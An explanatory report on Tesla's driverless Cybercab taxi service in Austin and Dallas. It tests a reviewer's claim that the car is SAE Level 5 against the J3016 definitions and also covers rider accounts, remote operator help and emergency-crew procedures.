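# Tesla's driverless Cybercab rides, the Level 5 claim and the contest with Waymo

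## What the Cybercab is and what the T3 reviewer claimed

The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat electric taxi, which passengers order through a phone app. Software drives the car, and nobody aboard can take over because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla opened the service to the public in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 and extended it to Dallas in November. Between those dates, the technology magazine T3 published *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*, in which Lowe (2026) called the car the first "Level 5" autonomous vehicle open to the public. Level 5 is the top of the scale that engineers use for automated driving. Waymo, named in the article's title, is Tesla's biggest rival.

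A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together can do all the moment-to-moment driving. Robotaxi with a capital R is Tesla's name for its own ride service and app. The service uses Cybercabs and the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla SUV with the usual controls. Tesla calls its driving software Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Despite the name, a human must supervise FSD the whole time in customers' own cars. A Cybercab has no controls that would let anyone aboard take over the driving.

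Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US driverless cab business in cabs deployed and trips completed, as Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*. Zoox, owned by Amazon, is a smaller competitor whose cabs, like the Cybercab, have no steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates US vehicle safety. It does not approve new vehicles in advance but can investigate them later, and it opened an audit of the Cybercab the day after the launch, according to Condon (2026) in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*.

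### The car and a ride in it

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), dated the day after the launch, gives the fullest description of the vehicle. The cabin has no steering wheel, pedals or glove box, and the hood does not open. Two passengers sit side by side in seats that recline separately but slide backward and forward together. The doors swing outward and upward. There are no side mirrors, and the front fenders have cameras, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*, written for fire and ambulance crews. Passengers adjust most settings on a central touchscreen, which is 22 inches across according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026).

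The trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet (572 litres) and up to 220 pounds (100 kg), which Tesla says is enough for two checked suitcases plus two carry-ons, or one small folded wheelchair. The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* calls the two-seat layout absurd for a taxi, since a family of three would need two cabs. The objection is weaker while the service also runs Model Ys. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* reported at launch that riders cannot request a Cybercab and that the car they get depends on group size and availability. A family of three would presumably get a Model Y.

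To order a ride, the passenger opens the Robotaxi app and enters a destination inside the service area, the mapped zone where a company offers rides. The app shows an estimated fare and waiting time, and a car sets off once the passenger confirms. As the car pulls up, its front lightbar shows a colour assigned to that ride, and the passenger checks the license plate against the one in the app. The car parks, flashes its hazard lights and opens a door when it detects the phone of the person who ordered it. If the car senses something in the door's path, the door stays shut, though a passenger can override this by holding down a button. According to Tesla's help page, the ride may be cancelled if the passenger doesn't appear within seven minutes.

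Passengers can sit in either seat. The door closes by itself after the passenger buckles up, and the trip starts only when everyone is buckled in, the doors and trunk are shut, and someone touches "Start Ride" on the screen. During the trip, the screen shows progress and an estimated time of arrival, and passengers can change the temperature, play music or play games. They have to use the phone app to change the destination. On arrival, the car shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights again. The passenger opens the door from the screen or with a light pull on the door lever, collects any luggage and completes the trip in the app, and then the doors close.

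The Cybercab has no brake pedal, but a passenger can stop it in three ways. The mildest is to touch "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app. The car then looks for a place at the side of the road and stops there "as soon as safely possible". For more urgent situations, a physical STOP button between the dome lights also tells the car to pull over. It ends the ride and connects the passenger to a Tesla support representative, who can speak through the cabin's speakers and may look through its camera. The last resort is the door lever. A light pull does nothing while the car is moving, but a full, firm pull upward releases the door mechanically, and the car then ends the trip and stops in its lane. At highway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla says the lever is only for imminent danger or a loss of power, and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident or death.

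None of these controls lets the passenger brake or steer directly. Each one sends a request to the software, which determines where and how the car stops. In practice, this differs from a Model Y robotaxi, which still has a steering wheel and pedals.

The service has a few other restrictions, either because the car has no driver or because the service is still new. Tesla does not allow children under 13 in the car. If a passenger wears the seat belt wrongly, the car may pull over or cancel the ride. The windows do not open fully "at this time".

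### From the 2024 reveal to Dallas

Tesla showed the Cybercab to the public in October 2024, at an evening event where its vehicles drove themselves past the crowd. Fortune (2024) likened the display to a fashion show. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, using Model Ys rather than Cybercabs. The electric-car site ArenaEV reported at the time that passengers needed an invitation, the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight inside a fixed part of the city, and a human "safety monitor" rode along. By September 2026 the service had spread to five more cities in Texas and Florida, and some of its cars ran with no safety driver.

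Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* that Tesla was testing the Cybercab itself on public roads in Austin by the start of July 2026.

The launch on 3 September was quieter than the reveal. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised "A Storm of Cybercabs" on X, and dozens of the gold-coloured cars went out onto the streets that day. But the evening event was invitation-only and, according to ArenaEV's *The Golden Wedge has arrived*, lasted about fifteen minutes. Musk did not take the stage. A few executives gave short technical talks, selected influencers took short rides, and more than two million people waited online for a livestream that never started.

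Tesla next began rolling out the Cybercab in Dallas, on or shortly before 19 November, when Kothari reported the rollout in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Only Austin and Dallas had Cybercabs then. Robotaxi also served Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami, all with Model Ys, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a human still supervises each car because of California's rules.

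Tesla's Robotaxi service can expand to a city without the Cybercab. In late October, CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026) listed San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville as Tesla's next four markets. San Antonio got Robotaxi within weeks, but with the Model Y. The number of Cybercabs is still growing quickly. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that Texas had 45 on its register at launch and 1,107 by late November, although riders had spotted fewer than half of those on the road.

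### What Lowe claimed

T3 published the article in its features section on 10 November and tagged it as opinion. It gives Lowe's verdict after a trip to Austin, which Lowe correctly described as the only city with Cybercabs at the time. An opinion piece doesn't need a test protocol, but this one also contains statements of fact, and even readers who see only the headline and the line beneath it will encounter several large ones.

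The reviewer's boldest claim is about the level of automation. According to the line under the headline, "Level 5 autonomy is live" in the car. The reviewer reasons that the Cybercab has no steering wheel and is "therefore" the first Level 5 vehicle operating for the public.

The levels come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving features from 0 to 5 according to what the system does and what a human must do. Up to Level 2, a human drives with more or less help. At Level 3, the system drives but can require a human to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within a limited operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and other conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 system has no such limit and can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could.

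So Lowe infers where the car can drive from a fact about its cabin. But The Autopian, which doesn't admire the design, refers to the Cybercab in passing as a Level 4 taxi.

The headline contains the other three claims. Lowe writes that Waymo's days "could be numbered", which is a hedged forecast, and makes a weaker claim about Uber, that the new car "poses questions" to the ride-hailing company. The third claim, that the Cybercab "marks the end of Cybertruck", Tesla's angular pickup, has a factual basis. Four days before the article appeared, *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year* (Revell, 2026) reported Musk's statement that Tesla would stop building the pickup at its Texas factory by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs. Tesla's plan for the factory has no bearing on how well the Cybercab drives.

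### What other riders reported

Many early riders liked the car as much as Lowe did. Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla owner whose posts about the company are widely read on X, took one of the first public rides and described a comfortable, spacious cabin with soft suspension. Another early rider, Tegtmeyer, found a night trip through Austin "so smooth and awesome", according to *Tesla Cybercab First Rides*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor. The Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 covered more such posts in *Cybercab投运后，用户实测来了* (2026), a report it republished from Shanghai Securities News five days after the launch. One Tesla owner took a Cybercab from a hotel to breakfast, felt like a VIP and compared the cabin to a living room on wheels. A disabled rider posted a video of moving from a wheelchair to the seat without much trouble. Tesla told Shanghai Securities News that it had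 set the seat at the height of a standard wheelchair and put braille markings on the doors and around the dome lights.

The complaints in these posts are mostly small. After five hours aboard, Merritt wanted a manual button for recirculating the air, a view from the rear camera, a way to wash the windshield, and the option of changing the destination on the car's own screen instead of the phone. Other riders asked for trips with several stops and for lights that would help them pick out their own car when a few Cybercabs park together. (The rider guide describes just such a light, so perhaps these riders missed it or it was not yet working.)

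Shanghai Securities News concluded from these accounts that riders no longer worry about whether the car can drive itself smoothly and now care about comfort. That seems too strong. The named riders are Tesla owners who posted within days of the launch, and Axios noted that Tesla had filled its first rides with influencers and loyalists. The passengers invited to the Model Y launch in 2025 also leaned toward Tesla bulls, according to Fortune (2025). They included Dan Ives, an analyst who was recommending the company's stock and who called the ride "very impressive". The riders' accounts may well be accurate, but people with this much goodwill are more likely to post about good rides, and a handful of good rides could be expected whether serious faults were rare or fairly common.

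The best-known critical account is a rider's mid-September post on the Reddit forum for Austin. The rider described booking a Cybercab from 99 Ranch Market, a supermarket, to the Domain, a shopping district. Both are in north Austin, about ten minutes apart by highway, but the trip took 70 minutes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported the post and explained that Tesla's robotaxis could not use highways. Other riders in the Reddit thread added that the cars also seemed to avoid level railroad crossings. If so, the car had to drive far south on surface streets, parallel to a commuter rail line, until it reached a bridge over the tracks in East Austin.

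The fare was $20, roughly the market rate. The app showed the price at booking but not how long the trip would take, so the rider didn't learn of the detour until they were in the car. The post's title described being held hostage for an hour, which was a joke, since a passenger can end the ride at any time.

This is one anonymous post, and the part about railroad crossings is the riders' guess. The highway limit is better supported, because Lambert reports it as a general restriction on Tesla's robotaxis at the time. Tesla's rider guide already describes what will happen if passengers ask to pull over on a highway, so the company evidently expected to lift the restriction. The story is weak evidence of bad driving, since the rider arrived and nothing in the account suggests that the car did anything dangerous. It is more useful as evidence of where the car could go and how it would compare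 with a taxi that takes the highway.

Lowe's two main claims also depend on those points. The first is that the Cybercab is a Level 5 vehicle, which depends on how Level 5 is defined and what limits the car still has. The second is that it threatens Waymo. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* had taken the opposite view at the launch, when its writer was "not convinced" that Tesla's driverless cars would catch up.

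## Is the Cybercab a Level 5 vehicle?

The Cybercab is not a Level 5 vehicle by the definition Lowe invokes, and Tesla does not claim that it is. In its emergency guide for fire and ambulance crews, Tesla writes that the Cybercab "is an SAE level 4, two-seat autonomous vehicle". Motor1 made the same mistake as Lowe in *We tested the driverless Tesla Cybercab in London*, an article about a car on show there after the 2024 reveal, which called the Cybercab Level 5, "meaning it needs no human controls". Both writers inferred the level from the cabin, but Level 5 differs from Level 4 in where and when the car can drive itself.

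### How SAE defines the levels

SAE International first issued J3016 in 2014 and published the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in April 2021. The German standards institute DIN lists a successor to the twin edition from the standards body ISO as a committee draft in its project entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The 2021 edition, which Texas law names, is the one to use for now.

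Three questions are enough to place a driving feature on the scale. The first is who does the driving, which SAE defines as the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination doesn't count, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. The second is whether a human or the system responds when a part breaks or the car reaches the edge of the conditions it was built for. SAE calls this response the fallback, and it includes, if necessary, bringing the car to a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state). The third is whether the conditions the car was built for, called its operational design domain, have limits.

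| Level | SAE's name | Who does the driving | Who handles failure | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, while the system either steers or controls speed | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed; human watches the road and supervises | Human | Limited |
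| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Human, who must stay ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column, and no column mentions a steering wheel.

The design domain can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on one set route. Another is a vehicle that works on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

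SAE defines Level 5 as the "sustained and unconditional (i.e., not ODD-specific) performance by an ADS" of all the driving and the fallback. ADS stands for automated driving system, and ODD for operational design domain. The system must be able to drive "anywhere within its region of the world", in any road conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage in a conventional car. Its design may not restrict it by weather, time of day or geography. But a Level 5 car could pull over and wait in conditions that would also stop a human driver. SAE's examples are a white-out snowstorm, flooded roads and glare ice.

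SAE also makes an exception for borders. A car that could handle every road in the United States would still be Level 5 if the law or the lack of a business case kept it out of Canada and Mexico, because neither limit is technological.

### The argument from the missing wheel

With its unstated step written in, the argument that Lowe makes for Level 5 goes:

1. The Cybercab has no steering wheel.
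2. Any vehicle without a steering wheel is Level 5.
3. So the Cybercab is Level 5.

The Cybercab has no steering wheel, but SAE rejects the rule that a vehicle without one must be Level 5. SAE uses the term "ADS-dedicated vehicle" for a vehicle designed to run without a driver on every trip, and notes that such a vehicle may come without a wheel or pedals. It then says the design domain explains why a system is "not Level 5 merely because it operates an ADS-dedicated vehicle".

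SAE International also publishes a one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), which includes a "local driverless taxi" among its examples of Level 4. According to the same column, pedals and a steering wheel "may or may not be installed". The Level 5 entry is "same as level 4", except that the feature can drive everywhere in all conditions. A Cybercab in Austin closely fits the Level 4 example.

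Lowe's rule also gives strange results in other cases. Driverless shuttles have carried people around airports for decades. SAE classes them as Level 4 because they run on a closed course behind barriers, but the rule would put them all at Level 5. Within Tesla's own service, a booking in Austin may bring either a Cybercab or a Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat. The rule would assign the two cars different levels for the same trip because the Model Y has a steering wheel, even though nobody uses it.

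### Trying the definition on cases

A shuttle with no steering wheel that only runs up and down one street is Level 4 if it does all its own driving and can bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. Press descriptions tend to make Level 4 sound more demanding. Quartz (2026), for instance, describes it as the designation for systems that can handle "typical driving conditions" on their own, but SAE doesn't require that.

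A missing steering wheel is neither enough for Level 5 nor required for it. A car with an ordinary wheel and pedals is Level 5 if its software can drive wherever a competent person could. SAE calls such a car a dual-mode vehicle, and gives the example of an owner who sends one empty to an airport to pick up family members and bring them home. The software remains Level 5 even if the owner drives the car by hand on other days.

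The Cybercab service does not allow trips outside its service area. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026) reported that the entire route has to stay inside the boundary, and put the Austin area at about 288 square miles (746 square kilometres) just before the launch, up from about 20 square miles in mid-2025. This looks like a limited design domain, but I would not call it proof of one.

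A company's service area can be smaller than the design domain of its cars. Tesla might in principle have software for the whole country and offer rides only where it has staff to clean and charge the cars. A defender of Lowe could then appeal to SAE's business-reasons exception, although SAE's own example is a national border, not the edge of a city.

The highway limit is better evidence. When Lambert reported the 70-minute detour in September, Tesla's robotaxis could not use highways, which ordinary drivers use every day. SAE would not automatically demote a system designed for Level 5 just because it couldn't handle a particular road. But a restriction on a whole class of roads suggests that Tesla did not yet intend the service to cover them.

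A severe storm is the hardest case to judge from inside the car. If the streets flood so badly that a sensible human would stop, a Cybercab can stop too and still be Level 5. If Tesla designed it to stop in heavy rain that other drivers are getting through by slowing down, it has a weather limit and is Level 4. The passenger sees the car pull over in both cases, and to tell them apart would have to know what a typical driver could manage in that weather and why the car stopped.

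### What Tesla told Texas

In May 2026 several news sites, including The Next Web in *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026), reported that Tesla had certified its robotaxis as Level 4 with the state of Texas. The public documents support a slightly weaker claim. The relevant law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), covers vehicles capable of Level 4 or Level 5 as J3016 defines them, and its authorization rules do not distinguish between the two. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' web page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists six points that an applicant must acknowledge about its vehicles, including that they can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. None of the six mentions a level. An applicant therefore implies that its vehicles are at least Level 4, but the required statement does not make it specify Level 4 or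 Level 5. The Miami Herald's wording, "SAE Level 4 or higher", is accurate.

The May filing also listed only Model Ys, 42 of them. Cybercabs first appeared in the state's register on 31 August, when Teslarati counted seven and then 45, under the authorization Tesla already held for its Model Ys. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a copy of the register from the following day, shows a single authorization for Tesla Robotaxi, LLC (AV8313426653583), with 269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs. It gives no level for either model. The copy dates the authorization to 14 May, but a spokesperson for the motor vehicle department gave 24 May in Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). One of the dates is presumably a mistake, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the answer about the level.

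The register shows that Tesla added Cybercabs to an existing list, and contains no separate Level 4 certificate for them. Tesla's explicit statement of the level is in the emergency guide, which is better evidence than the state form because under J3016 the manufacturer assigns the level. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), published by the Texas public safety department, has a section headed "Operational design domain". This heading is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, since the maker of a Level 5 car could include the section and describe the domain as unlimited.

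The Next Web noted that Tesla had told regulators most of its cars have Level 2 systems, but had not explained how some Model Ys in Austin came to be Level 4. Both classifications can be correct, because SAE assigns levels to driving features and one car can have several features. A Model Y whose owner must supervise the software is using a Level 2 feature. The same model can work as a Level 4 taxi if Tesla has designed the taxi software to do all the driving and handle its own failures. The classification would not show how well the software does this, which is a fair question to ask Tesla.

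### Was it the first?

Lowe also called the Cybercab the "first" such vehicle open to the public. That is hard to defend because Zoox opened its purpose-built shuttles to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, about a year before the Cybercab launch. The Autopian had reported in June 2025, when Tesla gave its first Austin rides, that Zoox would soon open the shuttles to the public there and in San Francisco. Zoox's early rides were free, but they still count against Lowe's claim, which concerns vehicles operating for the public.

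The Cybercab's missing steering wheel does not make it the first Level 5 vehicle, because Zoox's earlier shuttle has no steering wheel either. Lowe gives no other reason to think that either vehicle is Level 5.

### What can be said for Lowe

The best defence is that Lowe was describing the ride from the passenger's side. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Cybercab gives passengers "no way to take control in an emergency". Most cars described as self-driving are different. Some Level 4 features, for example, work only on a freeway, and a human has to drive the rest of the trip. Passengers in a Cybercab never have to drive and have no way to do so. To them, that is full automation, and it seems pedantic to object that the car won't go to Houston.

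Ordinary usage helps the defence a little. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because some people use it specifically for Level 5. Tesla invited guests to the launch to "experience the future of full autonomy", according to Teslarati. A reviewer who hears "full autonomy" and then finds that Level 5 is officially called "Full Driving Automation" could easily equate the two.

This defence applies equally to Level 4. Anyone aboard while a Level 4 system is driving is a passenger, with no duty to supervise or to respond to a failure. If "Level 5" meant only that nobody aboard can take over, it would cover a shuttle that runs on one street and leave no term for a car that can go anywhere. SAE specifically warns against calling a vehicle "fully automated" when it can only work within a particular city centre.

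SAE's reason for this is that, for people who cannot drive, only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that a car meets for people who can. The disabled rider who posted about moving from a wheelchair into a Cybercab can now take one across much of Austin, but not to a relative's house outside the service area, a limit that Level 4 allows and Level 5 does not.

Tesla's software already drives customers' cars far beyond Austin, but with a human supervising, which makes it Level 2 there. Those trips may well help Tesla extend the driverless service, though they don't show that Tesla has designed the Cybercab to handle the same roads unsupervised.

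### Why the level is not a grade

The Cybercab is on the same level as Waymo's robotaxis, which Waymo has long classed as Level 4. Lowe's article could easily lead a reader to think Tesla is a step ahead, because it sets "Level 5" beside a forecast of Waymo's decline. SAE says the levels are names for different divisions of work between human and machine, and that a higher number does not imply a better or more sophisticated system. It also forbids fractional levels, so adding highway driving would not make the Cybercab Level 4.5.

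A Level 4 airport shuttle has a simple task, because nothing unexpected is supposed to get onto its track. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology, even though a human has to stay ready to take over.

The manufacturer also assigns the level, and according to SAE, no practical set of tests could conclusively identify the level of a given feature. The level describes what the designers intend the system to do and what they intend to leave to people. Tesla still can't choose any level it likes, because a car designed only for certain roads or weather cannot be Level 5. But how well a car handles a particular ride doesn't change its level. The Next Web reported that Waymo paused service in five cities in May 2026 after its cars drove into standing water, and the cars remained Level 4 throughout. The "level 4" in Tesla's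 emergency guide likewise describes the car's design, not its crash rate.

A passenger can't tell from a missing steering wheel whether a car meets even Level 4. Under SAE's definitions, such a car can be only Level 3 if its system relies on a remote person to take over the driving when it fails. Relying on that person even occasionally rules out Level 4. Remote advice is compatible with Level 4, provided that the car keeps doing the driving.

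## Who helps when a driverless car cannot continue?

If a Cybercab gets stuck, the passenger cannot drive it. The software may be able to get the car moving again. If it can't, the car needs help from remote Tesla staff, a recovery crew, or firefighters and police. Waymo also employs people to help its cars remotely.

### Four meanings of "driverless"

"Driverless" can mean that nobody sits in the driver's seat, that no employee is aboard, that nobody follows or watches the car, or that nobody can intervene remotely. A car can be driverless in one sense but not another. In a March 2026 letter, Tesla told Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts, that it had run a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). But the service had started with safety monitors aboard, and after Markey's office published the letter,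 eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reported that most of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis still had a safety operator in the front passenger seat, with the driver's seat empty.

| Sense of "driverless" | Cybercab | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the driver's seat | Yes, since public rides began on 3 September 2026 | Yes, in the service Waymo described in February 2026 |
| No staff aboard | Yes, since 3 September 2026; both seats are for passengers | Yes, in the same service |
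| Nobody following or watching | Unclear; in March 2026, before the launch, Tesla described remote staff who wait for requests | No continuous remote watching, according to Waymo in February 2026 |
| Nobody able to intervene from afar | No | No |

In their letters to Markey, neither company mentions whether employees ever follow the cars on the road. The last row matters to a passenger stranded in an intersection, who would want someone to be able to reach the car.

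### Advising the car and driving it

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the SAE levels, explained the two kinds of remote help in an interview with SAE International after the 2021 revision. In her example, a double-parked vehicle is blocking a driverless taxi's lane. The taxi has to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane to get past, so it signals a person in the operations centre. That person could use remote driving, looking through the car's cameras and steering it around with a joystick linked to its steering and brakes. Or they could use remote assistance, sending an instruction to pass and leaving the car to carry it out.

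Wendling puts the taxi at Level 3 if the person uses the joystick and at Level 4 if the person only sends the instruction, though the passenger might not notice the difference. Someone using a joystick is driving the car, however far away they are, and a Level 4 system can't depend on a person to take over the driving. Wendling adds that a Level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself, but it stays at Level 3 because it can't guarantee this, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder.

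Waymo wrote to Markey that its staff only assist the car. They check whether the cabin is clean or occupied, respond to the car's requests for information and suggest paths around obstacles, and the car can reject a suggestion. In one video that Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, examined whether staff were assisting the cars rather than driving them remotely. Waymo has one tool that comes closer to driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane on a fast road to the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

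Tesla gives its operators more power. They can advise the car, change its path or destination, reboot its systems, and nudge it a short distance forward or back. They can also drive it, but they can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla told Markey that operators take control in "rare cases", after every other option has failed.

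Whether this makes Tesla's robotaxis Level 3 depends on when the operators take control. If a car needed an operator to steer it around a double-parked van, it would be Level 3 by Wendling's example. Tesla instead describes operators moving a car that is already in an awkward position, so that nobody has to wait for a field crew. If the software had first brought the car to a safe stop by itself, the operator is recovering a stopped car, which seems compatible with Level 4. Tesla's letter does not give enough detail about actual cases to settle the question.

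### From the fault to the tow truck

According to Tesla's instructions for emergency crews, quoted by The Autopian, a Cybercab that detects a problem with its connection or hardware should flash its hazard lights at about twice the normal rate and try to pull over at the nearest safe place. If this fallback manoeuvre succeeds, the car ends up parked, in a minimal risk condition. After a collision, the car should stop, park and switch off its autonomous mode where possible.

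A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may be stable but still block the traffic behind it. Sometimes nothing has broken, but the software can't find a way to proceed. The car then sends a request to a queue, and Tesla's internal software assigns it to an operator, who may offer advice first and take direct control last. After a collision, the car unlocks its doors and opens a voice line to Tesla's support staff, who can call 911. It also lowers the windows if the airbags have gone off.

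All of this remote help needs a working connection. A car that loses its connection can still pull over by itself, but someone may then have to go to it.

Getting the passenger out is fairly simple while the car has power. According to Tesla's emergency guide, a rescuer can press a button on the door pillar or ask Tesla to unlock the car remotely. If the button fails, the rescuer can reach through the window and pull the inside lever. Without power, the doors are heavy and won't stay open, and a closed window may shatter as the door opens.

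The car itself is harder to deal with, because it is quiet and may start moving again. Tesla tells crews to phone its support line and ask for the car to be immobilised, then to "cage" it by putting obstacles in front, behind and at the sides where its cameras can see them. They should also chock the wheels. Opening a door or unbuckling a passenger's seat belt should cause the car to park, but Tesla tells crews to keep the door open and wait until it confirms that the autonomous mode is off.

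The crew would usually ask Tesla to move the car remotely to clear the road, Gizmodo reported. A responder in uniform can also show a badge to a camera on the car and ask Tesla to let them drive it. They would use a joystick on the touchscreen, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. Two riders found the joystick on their screens but could not move the car with it, presumably as Tesla intends.

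If the joystick doesn't work, people can push the car a very short distance, but only if its low-voltage system still has power. The parking brake comes on if that power fails or if the car rolls faster than 5 mph. For any longer distance, a truck has to carry the car with all four tires off the ground.

### What Tesla and Waymo have disclosed

Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A senior, entirely US-based team handles collisions and talks to the police. The median one-way delay between car and agent was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the Philippine ones. Waymo said agents answered requests in "a matter of seconds" on average.

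With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo had 11,760 hours of agent time a week for more than 400,000 paid trips. That is less than two minutes per trip, even if no agent was ever idle. The agents therefore can't have been watching every ride from start to finish, but this calculation doesn't show how often a car needed their help.

No such calculation is possible for Tesla. It told Markey that its operators are employees in Austin and Palo Alto, that they must have held a US driver's license for at least three years, and that they typically work seven and a half hours a shift at the screen. It did not disclose:

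- how many operators it has at either site
- how often they intervene, or how often this changes what the car does
- how long the delay is between car and operator
- any crash or near miss in which remote help played a part
- its internal rules, such as how many cars one operator may cover

Tesla said that further answers would reveal trade secrets. Waymo also refused to disclose its incidents, its internal rules or how often its cars needed remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none of the seven companies questioned, including Zoox, disclosed how often their cars needed help. Tesla disclosed less than Waymo about staff numbers and delay.

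The missing delay figure matters more for Tesla than it would for Waymo. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres (4.4 feet) in that time. Tesla limits the speed and checks the connection before an operator takes over. These measures should reduce the danger, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the delay figure.

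Markey's office also worries that delay makes remote advice dangerous in a sudden emergency, but this is less convincing. Waymo's cars brake and swerve on their own in an emergency, and an agent needs seconds to answer anyway, so an extra tenth of a second from the Philippines makes little difference. A better reason for concern is that the overseas staff need only a Philippine license, though Waymo says it trains them in local road rules.

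Tesla wrote its letter more than five months before the Cybercab launch. Its operators may have different powers over the new car.

### When the help fails

The British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson booked two robotaxi rides in Texas for a newspaper column. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* reports that the first Cybercab stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there, while its onboard assistant said it was already moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and request another car. The second car drove past the destination and kept going, announcing that it was looking for a safe place to pull over, although Clarkson saw several.

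This is one passenger's account, with no explanation from Tesla and no word of any later changes. If it is accurate, the stalled car was a nuisance rather than a danger. It also shows that reaching a human doesn't necessarily get the car moving. The representative replaced the ride, which was probably the quickest solution for the passenger but left the car where it was.

A car can also keep driving when it should wait. In August 2026, a Tesla robotaxi drove through bollards that had boxed it in, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026).

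The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent held a US driver's license, whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, and why the car followed the advice, but it doesn't report an answer or a remedy.

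Bad information is probably harder for the car to reject than a bad path. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can use its sensor data to reject it. But if the car cannot identify what its sensors detect and the agent gives it the wrong answer, it may have little to check that answer against.

### What emergency crews need to know

Texas requires every company that runs commercial driverless vehicles to file a first-responder plan with the state's public safety department. The plan must specify how firefighters, police, ambulance crews and other emergency workers should interact with the vehicle, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans, including those for Tesla's Robotaxi, Waymo and Zoox.

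A useful plan has to cover how to recognise the vehicle, tell whether it is driving itself, reach the company, and stop, open and move the car. Tesla's plan for the Cybercab also covers how the car should respond to emergency crews. It should pull over for an emergency vehicle behind it with lights and sirens on, obey clear hand signals, and follow a path marked with cones.

The crews did not always get this information early enough. About four weeks before Tesla's first Austin rides in June 2025, the city's fire and transportation departments told Fortune (2025) that they had not yet received the guides Tesla had promised, although the company was testing a car alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street. Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that the city's first responders had completed training for the Cybercab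 by the end of September 2026.

Training has not removed all the objections. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Texas firefighters want federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars. *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026) described the worry that the touchscreen might not work for a firefighter with gloved, sweaty or dirty hands, or after the car is damaged.

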